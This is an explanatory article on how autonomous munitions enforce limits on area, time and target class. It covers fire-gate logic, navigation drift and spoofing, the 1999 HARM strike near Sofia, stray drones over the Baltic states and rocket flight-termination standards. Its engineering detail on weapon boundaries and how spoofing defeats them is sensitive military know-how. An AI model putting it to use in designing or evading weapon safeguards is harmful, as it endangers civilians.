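# Limits on area, time and target type in autonomous munitions, and self-destruction when the limits lapse

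## What an autonomous munition is and how its limits work together

An autonomous munition is a weapon that selects and attacks a target after launch without a further human decision, and is used up in the attack. A crew launches it toward a region where they expect targets to be, its sensors search that region, and if onboard software finds an object of the right kind, the munition flies into it and detonates. One example, Israel's Harpy, dates from the early 1990s. It is a drone that detects radars by their emissions and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in an online law and policy journal, counts it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's own definition. Many autonomous munitions are also loitering munitions, which can fly over an area for minutes or hours before they attack, though operators steer many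 loitering munitions to the target themselves. Autonomous munitions are useful largely because they need no radio link. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives operations with degraded or blocked communications as their expected use.

Nobody approves the individual attack, so people have to control it beforehand through engagement limits, which are fixed conditions, set before launch or built in, that must hold for the munition to attack. The permitted area is the region, drawn by the operator, where the munition may attack. The time window is the period when it may attack. The target class is the kind of object it may attack, as recognized by its sensors, such as an emitting radar or a tank. The engagement cap is the maximum number of attacks a system may make without new human approval. A munition whose limits lapse before it attacks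 still carries a live warhead, so many designs include self-neutralization, an automatic way for the weapon to make itself harmless. It may self-destruct, by detonating or breaking itself up, or self-deactivate, when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs down permanently.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Public debate takes many of its terms from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026. The definitions below come from the 2023 text.

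An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous system that can also fire without approval, but its design lets an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in at the end by itself. The Congressional Research Service matches the three types, in order, to the more familiar phrases human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop, and notes that the categories depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the machine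 is. A simple radar-hunting drone can therefore be autonomous while a missile with a far better computer is not.

The directive defines a "specific target group" as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. It expressly excludes a general class or type of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who restricts a munition to a target class has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. A weapon sent to attack any tank of a given model in a given valley is autonomous, even if the valley is very small.

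The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less sharp than this suggests. The directive also counts homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the selected targets are the only ones in view when the seeker switches on. A small field of view and a short flight help keep the missile to those targets. With a wider area and more time, the same seeker would be searching for targets rather than locking on to one that a person chose. Just Security describes a case in between, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear under the directive whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks, even within the original search area. Limits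 on area and time therefore partly determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous, as well as restraining those that do.

The directive's guidelines aim to reduce what it calls unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A false attack, in which a munition strikes something outside its permitted class, such as a bus that the software classified as a missile launcher, is an unintended engagement. So is a strike on a real launcher that kills far more bystanders than the law, the rules and the commander's intent allow, even if every sensor and line of code worked. The definition fits badly when the intention itself is mistaken. For example, a commander relying on old intelligence might draw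 the permitted area around the wrong village, where the munition then destroys exactly the kind of truck the operator specified.

### One mission from launch to expiry

Before launching a hypothetical munition built to attack air-defense radars, the operator enters a ten-by-ten-kilometer square, a 40-minute time window and the target class "emitting radar".

The munition may pass over friendly troops or towns on its way to the square, so its warhead should stay unarmed during transit. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a manual for engineers and managers of unmanned weapons, advises loading and energizing weapons as late as possible in the sequence of operations. Under the guide, whether a weapon's state is safe depends on the phase of the mission. Being armed is unsafe in storage or before deployment but acceptable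 during an engagement. A designer can therefore use the area and time limits twice, first as conditions for arming and then as conditions for attack.

The munition starts searching once it is inside the square and the time window is open. The permitted area shapes its flight path, and the time window limits how much ground the seeker can cover. When the seeker picks up a signal, recognition software compares it with what it has stored or learned about radars and labels it, usually with a confidence level. If the label is in a permitted target class and the other limits hold, the munition dives. During the dive, a vehicle can drive up or the radar can go silent, so an operator-supervised version would give the operator a last, short chance to call off the attack.

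If no radar transmits within the 40 minutes, the munition may no longer attack, but it still exists and must either go somewhere or make itself harmless.

### The fire gate

The limits meet in a single check just before the attack, the fire gate. In logical form it is a conjunction:

**attack allowed = (position in permitted area) AND (time in window) AND (object in target class) AND (attacks so far < cap)**

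The four conditions can be true or false in sixteen combinations, and an attack is allowed only when all four are true. A single false condition therefore forbids an attack, and the others cannot make up for it, as they could if the software added up a score. If the seeker identifies a radar with near certainty in minute 41, the munition still may not attack it, because the time window has closed. Adding another condition can only shrink the set of permitted attacks.

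The weapon fires only if all four conditions are true, so one wrong reading is enough to keep it from firing at a legitimate target. An enemy therefore needs to spoil only one input to make the weapon less effective. The cautious approach is to count a missing value, such as a lost position fix, as false. This is consistent with the guide's precept that operators should consider an unmanned system unsafe until they can verify a safe state, but it prevents still more attacks on legitimate targets. The Department of Defense directive acknowledges this tension between safety and effectiveness in its definition of failure, where minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

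The gate applies exact logic to inputs that can be wrong. The position is an estimate from a navigation system that can drift or that an enemy can deceive. The label comes from recognition software, which makes mistakes. The clock and the count are usually the most dependable of the four inputs. The gate guarantees only that the munition will not attack when its own instruments place it outside the area. If the position estimate is wrong, the munition could still attack outside the area.

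The cap on the number of attacks is trivial for a single munition, which destroys itself in its first attack. It matters when one person launches many munitions, or when a system carrying several weapons fires them in turn. If twenty munitions cannot communicate, none can count the others' attacks, so the only cap that is certain to hold is the number launched.

### When a condition fails

When its limits prevent a munition from attacking, it is still in the air carrying an explosive. Department of Defense policy, set out in the directive, requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended to end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator. How a munition in flight ends an engagement depends mostly on which condition failed.

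If the munition finds an object of the wrong class, it keeps searching, since the next object may qualify. If wind or a navigation correction has put it outside its permitted area, it can turn back. When it reaches the cap, it should ask the operator, because the cap is meant to force a fresh human decision. Once the time window closes, the munition cannot get back inside it without new instructions, so it has to leave, if its makers built it to land and be reused, or self-neutralize.

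Under the guide's precepts for these exits, operators should be able to set alternative recovery points before or during the mission. The design should include an abort function that brings the system to a safe state, and after a safety-significant failure the system should move to a safe state that its designers configured in advance. "Safe" here means an acceptable level of risk for the circumstances. That risk is greater for a munition than for a surveillance drone, because a munition that falls without exploding may remain on the ground as a dud, and one that explodes in the air drops fragments on whatever is below.

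Asking the operator also has a drawback, since it requires a working radio link. People buy autonomous munitions in large part because they work without one. Where jamming is heaviest, the munition can't reach the operator and follows whatever default its designers or operators chose before launch.

### Why the gate is fixed code placed after recognition

Programmers have difficulty writing rules by hand that distinguish a radar or a tank from everything that resembles it, so the recognition software may rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from many examples. According to the Department of Defense guide, this weakens the usual ways of showing that software is safe. There may be no written specification to check the learned software against, and no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal every possible behavior. If the software continues to learn after the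 tests, its behavior may change and invalidate them. Some programs also give different answers when the same scenario is run again.

The guide proposes surrounding the unpredictable part of the system with a predictable one. It coins the term "deterministic checkpoint" for a point at which a person or software reviews the autonomous software's plan and can approve it or intercede. Where no human can be in or on the loop, the guide recommends that designers consider building checkpoints into the software or the system's architecture to provide assurance, while the system is running, that an autonomous function stays within set bounds of duration, space and movement. A fire gate is a checkpoint that adds limits on target class and number of engagements. In the sequence the guide describes, the checkpoint issues a task to the autonomous function, starts a bounds check on the plan it returns,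 and authorizes or rejects the plan based on the result. In semi-autonomous operation, the checkpoint instead sends the plan and the result to the operator, who makes the final choice, so the same gate can serve both kinds of weapon with only this last step changed.

"Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same output. Engineers can specify what a comparison of a few numbers should do and verify that it does so, in software or in a circuit, but they cannot do this for a recognizer that takes in thousands or millions of sensor values. Civil aviation has a comparable arrangement in ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that the guide cites. Under this standard, a trusted safety monitor and simple recovery functions keep a complex, less trusted function within bounds.

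The position of the gate matters as much as its simplicity. Placed last, the gate can stop an attack command from the learned software. If the check came before that command, nothing would stop an error in the software from reaching the warhead. The gate must also be independent of the recognition software, because a fault there that could alter the stored boundary or the clock would make the gate's checks unreliable. Under two of the guide's precepts, designers should separate safety-significant software physically and functionally as appropriate, and minimize single faults and shared causes that create serious risks.

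The gate can confirm that the label "radar" is on the permitted list, but not that the object is a radar. Fixed code therefore gives strong assurance about the limits on area, time and number, provided the instruments are accurate. It gives very little assurance about target class, because classification still depends on the part of the system that engineers find hardest to verify. The guide states in general terms that its mitigations do not fully prevent mishaps.

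### Who sets the limits

The operator sets some limits for each mission, and the manufacturer builds others into the munition. The operator chooses the area, the time window, the target class and the number of munitions to launch. The manufacturer determines which classes the operator can choose from, how long the munition can stay in the air, what must happen before it arms, how it neutralizes itself, and the logic of the gate. Where the two sets of limits overlap, the tighter one governs, so a munition with fuel for one hour can fly for only an hour even if the operator sets a six-hour window.

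For the first group, the Department of Defense guide relies on the operator. Weapons should fire only with human consent, or with the consent of an authorized controller (which may be software) together with criteria that the operator has set or verified. Autonomous functions should engage only targets that an authorized human has defined beforehand. For the second group, although the guide favors letting people switch autonomous behaviors on and off in the field, it allows designers to restrict that freedom for functions meant to reduce risk.

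Each source of limits has its own weakness. The operator can fit the area and time window to the situation, but only as well as the available information allows. A tired or hurried operator can set them far too wide, and the gate will still enforce them. Built-in limits hold whatever the operator's state of mind, but the manufacturer sets them without knowing the particular place where the weapon will be used. Other restraints are neither set by the operator nor built into the weapon. Just Security notes that certain weapons can already operate autonomously and count as semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. An order can lift that kind of restraint overnight, without any change to the weapon.

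Engagement limits can rule out some harms, make others less likely and leave others untouched, as the invented radar-hunter shows. An airport radar sixty kilometers outside the square is safe as long as the navigation is sound. A weather radar inside the square, with emissions like those of the real target, is not safe, and a smaller square or a shorter window only makes the munition less likely to come across it. None of the four limits protects a family living beside the air-defense radar, because the operator permitted an attack on that radar, in that place and at that hour.

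## The permitted area: how a munition knows where it may attack

A radar far outside the permitted area is safe from attack only if the munition's computer has the correct boundaries for that area and the munition's correct position. The operator draws the area as a polygon on a map, usually with a lower and an upper height limit. In flight, the navigation system keeps estimating the munition's position, and software checks whether the estimate lies inside the polygon. The software also keeps a safety margin along the edges, because the estimate is never exact and the munition covers some distance before it can turn or strike.

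### Testing whether a point lies inside

The computer stores the polygon as a list of corners, each with a latitude and a longitude. It can treat the ground as flat if the area is only a few kilometers across. The software draws an imaginary straight line from the munition's position to a point far outside the polygon and counts how many sides the line crosses. The munition is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even or zero. The method also works for irregular shapes. If the operator draws a U-shaped area around a town, a line running east from the town crosses the inner and outer sides of the U's right arm, which makes two crossings, so the town is outside. The software also compares the munition's height with the upper and lower limits. These limits mainly govern the flight, for example by keeping the munition below crewed aircraft, because an attack on a ground target ends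 at ground level.

Operators can also draw an exclusion zone, in which the munition may not attack. Unlike a permitted area, which protects every place outside it, an exclusion zone leaves unprotected any place the operator did not think to list.

Boundaries rarely fail because of this geometry and mostly because of the numbers that go into it.

### The munition, the target and the point of impact

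The first condition of the fire gate, "position in permitted area", can refer to the munition's own position, the target's position or the point where the munition will strike. These can lie on different sides of the area's boundary. For example, a munition circles 300 meters inside the eastern edge of its area, and its seeker picks up a radar two kilometers farther east. A gate that tests only the munition's position would allow this attack on a target outside the area. If the munition were outside and the radar inside, the same gate would block an attack that the operator wanted.

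Testing the target's position is enough for a stationary radar. But a truck driving at 60 kilometers per hour covers about 330 meters during a 20-second dive, so it can be inside the permitted area when the dive begins and outside when it ends. The predicted impact point takes this movement into account. It also matters most to people on the ground, because the warhead does its damage there. The software has to keep recalculating this point during the dive for as long as the munition can still break off the attack.

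The munition calculates the target's position by adding the direction and distance to the target to its own estimated position, so any navigation error carries over in full. The seeker adds further errors, especially if it measures only direction. For a munition one kilometer up, a radar ten kilometers away is about six degrees below the horizontal. If the munition calculates the distance from that angle, a one-degree error can give a result as short as 8.5 kilometers or as long as 12.1. The error shrinks as the munition gets closer, which is another reason to repeat the test.

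### How the safety margin shrinks the area

A munition that loses satellite navigation may have to rely on an inertial unit, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers. Starting from the last known position, the computer adds up every turn and change of speed to estimate where the munition is, but small measurement errors also add up. If the estimate drifts by an assumed 1.8 kilometers per hour, it may be wrong by 0.9 kilometers in any direction after 30 minutes.

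In a permitted area of 5 by 5 kilometers, the munition would then have to treat a strip 0.9 kilometers wide along every side as forbidden. Each side of the usable square shrinks by twice the margin, to 3.2 kilometers, and the area falls from 25 to about 10 square kilometers. In general, for a square with sides of length L:

**usable area = (L − 2 × drift rate × time)²**

| Minutes without satellite navigation | Margin (km) | Usable part of a 5 × 5 km area (km²) |
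|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 16.8 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 83 | 2.5 | 0 |

The usable area depends on the shape of the permitted area as well as its size. A corridor of 2.5 by 10 kilometers also covers 25 square kilometers, but a margin of 0.9 kilometers on every side leaves only 5.7 of them usable. An operator who draws a thin strip along a road therefore loses most of it soon after the satellite signal fails.

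The steady drift is a simplification, because a constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. The risk also depends on whether 0.9 kilometers is the largest possible error or a typical one. If it is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, a munition whose computer places it exactly on the inner line has about a one-in-six chance of actually being outside the permitted area. Doubling the margin cuts that chance to about one in 44 but leaves only two square kilometers inside the inner line, and tripling it leaves none.

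If the munition itself must stay inside the area, the margin also has to cover its turns. At 50 meters per second and a bank of 30 degrees, a small aircraft turns in a circle with a radius of about 440 meters. A munition heading straight for the boundary therefore needs at least that distance to turn parallel to it, plus 50 meters for every second of delay. Together with the 0.9 kilometers for drift, this brings the usable area below five square kilometers. An operator who cares only about where attacks land can let the munition cross the boundary and omit the allowance for turning, but must then allow for how far the munition may miss its aim point.

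The margin around an exclusion zone extends outward. A circle with a radius of 500 meters around a hospital covers 0.8 square kilometers, and adding the same 0.9-kilometer margin increases that to 6.2. If the hospital is in the middle of the 5-by-5-kilometer area, the munition may attack in only about four square kilometers after both margins are applied. Poor navigation therefore forces a choice between a much less useful weapon and a less reliable boundary.

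### The missile that hit a house near Sofia

The AGM-88 High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, is an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. Crews often fire it at a particular radar that threatens them, so it is usually closer to an ordinary homing missile than to an autonomous munition. The version in service in the 1990s could not enforce a permitted area, and during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, one landed outside Yugoslavia.

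On the evening of April 28, 1999, a Yugoslav ground radar locked on to a NATO aircraft, which fired a HARM in self-defense. According to NATO's account in CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, the radar then went off the air, and the missile strayed into Bulgaria. It wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, about five kilometers from the city center, but hurt no one. Analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* speculated that Yugoslav forces had deliberately provoked the shot near the border and then switched off the radar. Without a signal to follow, the missile would have flown to the end of its range, which the newspaper gives as 30 miles in its article and 50 miles in an accompanying graphic. The longer figure fits better, since the house was 30 miles inside Bulgaria according to the newspaper and 40 according to CBS News. A British minister told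 Parliament that six missiles had fallen on Bulgarian territory during the war, five of them fired in error by NATO aircraft (Hansard, 1999). None of them caused injuries.

A rule against attacking anything outside Yugoslavia would not have saved the house because, on NATO's account, the missile had lost its target and did not select another in Sofia. A boundary that only limits where a missile may attack can stop its seeker from homing in on a radar outside the area, but it does not control where the missile falls after losing its target. Keeping it from falling outside the area requires control over its flight. The HARM had some protection of this kind. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, a HARM launched toward a known radar in its "pre-briefed" mode destroys itself if the radar shuts down before the missile has locked on. The Sofia missile's situation was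 different because it was fired in self-defense at a radar that was transmitting.

The motive for giving the HARM satellite navigation predates Sofia. *International HARM precision navigation upgrade* (Löffler and Nielson, 2003) traces the upgrade to attacks on friendly targets, most notably in the Gulf War of 1991. The United States, Germany and Italy jointly sponsored the project, which added a new inertial unit and a GPS receiver with protection against false signals. *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), describes two kinds of limits in the upgraded missile. It homes in on radars within "missile impact zones", and operators can also enter zones of exclusion where it may not search. In one live firing, the missile passed over a first target outside the impact zone for a second target within it. It came close enough for its warhead to have destroyed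 the simulated radar, and hit the ground inside the zone.

The US Air Force and the manufacturer, Raytheon, developed a similar upgrade. AIN's *Raytheon HDAM takes HARM to new heights* (2008) contrasts it with the standard missile, whose highly sensitive seeker targets radars over a wide area, and reports three successful test firings in 2007. The trade publication FlightGlobal reports that the navigation system of a later Air Force version, the AGM-88F, keeps the missile on target and out of exclusion zones even if the target radar stops transmitting or a decoy starts. In one test, an F-16 fired the missile at a target while a decoy transmitted inside an exclusion zone, and the missile ignored the decoy. FlightGlobal notes that such a zone could represent a country outside the war, as Bulgaria was in 1999.

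These tests are good evidence that zone limits work when the position data are right. The published accounts describe decoys and targets outside the permitted zone, but no jammed or falsified satellite signals. The tests also don't show whether the upgrade would have prevented the Sofia accident. A missile that stores the radar's location can fly there after the radar stops transmitting, but someone must have drawn the zones beforehand, and the crew in 1999 was reacting to a sudden threat.

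### Jammed and false satellite signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from differences in how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. WTOP's *Europe faces a Ukrainian drone problem as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* describes two ways an enemy on the ground can interfere with these signals, which come from about 20,000 kilometers away. Jamming means transmitting a strong signal on the same frequencies, which prevents the receiver from calculating its position. Spoofing means transmitting imitation signals, which cause the receiver to calculate a wrong position.

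Jamming is the lesser danger to a boundary, because the software can detect that the position is missing. It can then forbid all attacks, or switch to the inertial unit and widen the margin as time passes. Neither response makes the munition more likely to attack outside the area.

Spoofing can make a munition attack outside its permitted area while still passing every test. Suppose that false signals put the calculated position six kilometers west of the true one. When the munition's computer places it in the middle of the 5-by-5-kilometer area, the munition is actually six kilometers farther east. In effect, the permitted area has moved six kilometers east and no longer overlaps with the one the operator drew. A target of the permitted class that appears there within the time window passes the fire gate. A safety margin of 0.9 kilometers doesn't prevent this, because it covers accidental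 errors up to that size, and an enemy can create a larger one.

A second source of position makes spoofing harder. If the inertial unit may have drifted by 0.9 kilometers after 30 minutes, the software can accept a disagreement of up to that size with the satellite receiver and treat anything larger as a fault. This comparison exposes large false shifts, so the margin has to cover only small ones. It works only if the two sources are independent, but navigation systems commonly use satellite fixes to correct the inertial unit's drift, so a false signal that shifts the position slowly enough can corrupt both. With only two sources, the software also can't determine which is wrong, so the cautious response to a fault is to stop attacking.

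Interference also affects many munitions at once. If navigation faults occurred at random, with a one percent chance for each munition, an operator launching a hundred could expect one to stray. But a spoofing transmitter can push every passing munition in the same direction, so either none stray or most do.

### Stray drones over Poland, the Baltic states and Finland

The war in Ukraine has provided many examples of unmanned weapons flying far off course. Most of these weapons are long-range attack drones sent to places that people chose before launch, so they are good evidence about navigation but poor evidence about how autonomous munitions select targets.

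On the night of September 9, 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. WTOP reports about 20 drones, and other counts exceed 30. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, Belarus said jamming had thrown drones off course, and President Trump suggested it could have been a mistake. The number of drones does not show whether the incursion was deliberate, because jamming across a region could also divert many at once.

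In 2026 most of the strays were Ukrainian. Ukraine was attacking the Russian oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga, which lie close to Finland and Estonia. On March 23 a drone crashed in Lithuania, and on March 25 one hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia and another came down in the Latvian district of Krāslava. The Polish research institute OSW considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause of all three cases (*The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, 2026). More drones came down in Finland in the following days. On May 7 two entered Latvia, and one of them struck an empty oil tank in Rēzekne, nearly 50 kilometers from the Russian border, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Latvia's defense minister and then its prime minister resigned. On May 19 a Romanian F-16 shot down a Ukrainian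 drone over southern Estonia. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026) calls this NATO's first drone shootdown in Baltic airspace.

The incidents continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova report that at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before November 11, and that one alert covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people (*Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). An unidentified drone briefly entered Latvia on November 27, according to Reuters (*Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say*, 2026).

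Finland's investigation gives the firmest account of a cause. Finnish police and border guards concluded that interference with satellite navigation, combined with wind, had diverted four Ukrainian drones in March and April, as Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026) reports. Kurs' *Finland completes investigation into incidents involving Ukrainian UAVs* adds that all four carried explosives and that Finland was not their target. Without a satellite signal, a drone that steers only by compass and airspeed drifts with the wind, and a crosswind of ten meters per second would carry it 18 kilometers off course in half an hour. That is twenty times the error in the earlier example, which assumed a working inertial unit.

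People disagree more about whether Russia diverts the drones on purpose. The Lithuanian foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said that Russia was "deliberately" redirecting Ukrainian drones into Baltic airspace, and Ukraine's foreign ministry made the same accusation. An adviser at the Estonian defense ministry, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia’s propaganda* (2026), said only that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted". The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) treats the strays mainly as a side effect of Russia's defenses, which rely heavily on jamming and spoofing because conventional air defense cannot cope with so many drones. It adds that only a small number of the hundreds launched toward northwestern Russia have strayed. Russian pro-war channels claimed that the Baltic states and Finland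 let Ukraine use their airspace. Meduza found no independent confirmation of this, and Latvia denied it.

The side-effect explanation needs fewer assumptions, since Russia has an obvious reason to disrupt navigation around ports under attack. Some diversions may still be deliberate, because a drone that drifted and one that an enemy steered can end up in the same place. The difference matters when designing a boundary, since a safety margin can cover wind and sensor drift but not an enemy who chooses the size of the error.

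A software boundary along the Russian border would have helped with some of these flights. A drone that detected jamming could have kept its warhead unarmed, although it would still have come down with explosives on board. A drone whose navigation system falsely placed it inside Russia would still have passed its boundary test after crossing the border.

### Flight termination on rocket ranges

Rocket engineers have a similar problem, because a rocket that leaves its planned path can reach a town within minutes. Test ranges therefore often require a flight termination system, which ends the flight by cutting the engines, making the rocket uncontrollable or breaking it up. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command by radio. An autonomous flight termination system on board checks the flight against fixed rules that engineers load before launch, and ends it if the rocket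 breaks them.

Such a system enforces its boundary by ending the flight, whereas a fire gate only withholds an attack. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, requires termination when the vehicle breaks its flight safety limits, flies erratically or starts to break up. Termination must be irrevocable once it begins, and the debris must not endanger any protected area even in the worst wind. The boundary must therefore lie far enough from protected areas to leave room for falling debris.

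The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, which means engineers must have good grounds for saying that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand times. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already contained the same figure for launches. Proving it by destroying rockets would be impractical, because engineers would need 2,995 trials without a failure, the smallest number for which 0.999 raised to that power is below 0.05. The standard instead counts the requirement as met if the designers follow its design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight.

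The rules require an autonomous system to have at least two adequate and independent tracking sources. No single failure in the tracking system may produce a false position that the system can't detect, and the tracking data may not drop out for more than three seconds. If one of the sources is the rocket's own inertial unit, the system must validate it against an independent source after every critical event in the flight. The termination system must also keep working when other systems on the vehicle fail. Even an autonomous system that meets these requirements needs specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range before it may replace the radio command.

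Munition makers could borrow much of this, especially the requirement for independent position sources. The reliability figure is harder to apply because it describes whether the system will end a flight when it should, under conditions that the engineers foresaw and tested. A munition's boundary has to work against an enemy who is trying to falsify the munition's position, possibly for half an hour at a time, while the range standard allows a tracking gap of three seconds. Range officials can also clear people from the area where wreckage may fall, but munitions fly over land where people live, so blowing one up at the boundary endangers them.

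### Correct code and wrong coordinates

A boundary can also fail because the operator enters the wrong area, even if the navigation works perfectly. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometers, so an operator who types 48.51 instead of 48.15 moves the area 40 kilometers north. Someone who reads "48 degrees 30 minutes" from a map and enters it as 48.30 degrees moves it 22 kilometers south, because 30 minutes is half a degree. The software then works as designed but confines the munition to the wrong area. Additional position sources don't help, because they all correctly place the munition inside the area the operator entered.

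Some checks before launch can catch mistakes in entering the coordinates. The software can draw the polygon on a map for a second person to compare with the order, or reject an area that lies outside the region of the operation. These checks work less well if the person who entered the coordinates and the person who checks them rely on the same faulty information.

On May 7, 1999, nine days after the Sofia accident, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later told Congress that analysts had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly, and that the bombs hit the coordinates the planners had supplied. China did not accept that explanation. The databases that should have revealed the error also lacked the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved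 there three years earlier.

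## The time window: how long the operator's knowledge stays valid

The databases behind the Belgrade bombing were three years out of date, but an operator's knowledge of a permitted area can go out of date within minutes. Suppose an operator studies drone video of the area, sees air-defense vehicles and no civilians, and launches a munition. While it flies, families may come down the road, friendly troops may advance and the enemy may leave. The munition's sensors are designed to detect the target class and may not detect any of these changes. The time window limits how old the operator's information can be when the munition attacks.

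The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any moment while the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, but the operator faces the same practical difficulty under any definition. For example, a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, and an operator who sees it full of soldiers at noon knows little about who will be in it at one o'clock.

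Some facts about a target area stay true longer than others. A bridge will be in the same place tomorrow, and a fixed radar probably will, but a mobile launcher can leave in minutes. The time window has to be short enough to account for the fastest-changing fact that could make the attack wrong, which is often whether civilians are present.

People with quite different aims have proposed time limits. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), from a British group that campaigns for restrictions on weapons, calls for legal obligations covering the time, duration and location of use. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes time, geography and discernment as tests of meaningful human control. The US directive required a time limit before it required an area limit, which Scharre (2023) points out is new in the 2023 text.

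### Civilians who arrive after the last look

Suppose the operator's last look showed an empty area, and civilians enter it at random, two per hour on average. In any one minute, the chance that someone enters is about 1 in 30, so the chance that nobody does is 29/30. For ten minutes in a row without an arrival, the chance is 29/30 multiplied by itself ten times, or 71 percent. Cutting the time into ever shorter steps gives the exact formula, with t as the number of hours since the last look:

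**chance that nobody has entered = e^(−2t)**

The probability that nobody has entered the area is 72 percent after 10 minutes, 37 percent after half an hour and 14 percent after an hour. An operator who wants to be 90 percent sure that nobody has entered must limit the age of the picture to about three minutes. In a remote desert with one arrival every ten hours, the same 90 percent allows 63 minutes, so the safe window for a given weapon depends on how often people arrive where it is used.

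The formula assumes a steady rate and people who arrive independently, but real traffic comes in bursts and groups. If the average of two people per hour includes a morning rush of eight per hour when a market opens, the chance that nobody enters during ten minutes of the rush is only 26 percent. If the same two people per hour come as families of four, one family arrives every two hours on average, so the area stays empty longer, but an attack while a family is there endangers four people.

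People also leave the area. If everyone who enters leaves after 20 minutes, only arrivals in the last 20 minutes matter, and the chance that the area is empty at a given moment stops falling at 51 percent. By then, someone who knew the usual traffic but had never seen the video could predict whether the area is empty as well as the operator could.

### Clocks, end times and endurance

Designers can limit how long a munition operates with a timer that starts at launch or arming, a fixed end time, or the fuel or battery that keeps it flying. The timer and end time are software limits that the operator can choose for each mission, while fuel or battery endurance is a physical limit.

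When the clock starts matters because information ages from the last look at the area, which may come well before launch. If a photograph is 20 minutes old at launch, the flight takes 15 minutes and a ten-minute window opens when the munition reaches the area, the last permitted attack relies on a picture 45 minutes old. At two arrivals per hour, the chance that nobody has entered since the photograph is 22 percent, compared with 72 percent if only the ten-minute window is counted. If the clock starts when the munition reaches the area, a headwind or a late launch makes the picture older still by delaying the whole window.

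A fixed end time, such as 14:40, avoids this problem because delays shorten the search without changing the maximum age of the picture. However, the munition needs the correct time of day, and an operator who enters local time into a system that runs on universal time can shift the end by hours. Satellite receivers also get time and position from the same signals, so a spoofer may be able to falsify both. A counter of elapsed seconds needs no outside signal, and an ordinary quartz oscillator typically gains or loses less than a second in an hour. The software can apply both limits and close the window at whichever comes first. It must also prevent any dive that cannot finish in time, since a 20-second dive that starts one second before the deadline ends 19 seconds after it.

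Some otherwise similar weapons differ in endurance. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, compare the HARM and the Harpy, which both attack radars. Dividing each weapon's range by its top speed, they find that the HARM stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy, a loitering weapon, for at least 2.7 hours. The Harpy's sensor and software need not be any more sophisticated. If an area is empty at launch and gets an average of two visitors per hour, the chance that nobody has arrived by the end of the flight is 86 percent for the HARM and less than 1 percent for the Harpy.

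Fuel limits how long a munition can fly, even if someone mistypes the time limit or the software fails. But manufacturers choose the fuel load for the longest mission they expect to sell, and the time left for searching depends on the wind and is longer when the munition is launched closer to the area.

Running out of fuel ends a munition's flight but doesn't by itself make the warhead safe, because the fuze, which sets off the explosive, may have its own charged battery. Landmines need no fuel to wait for a target and can stay dangerous for years after a war.

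### A ship beyond the horizon

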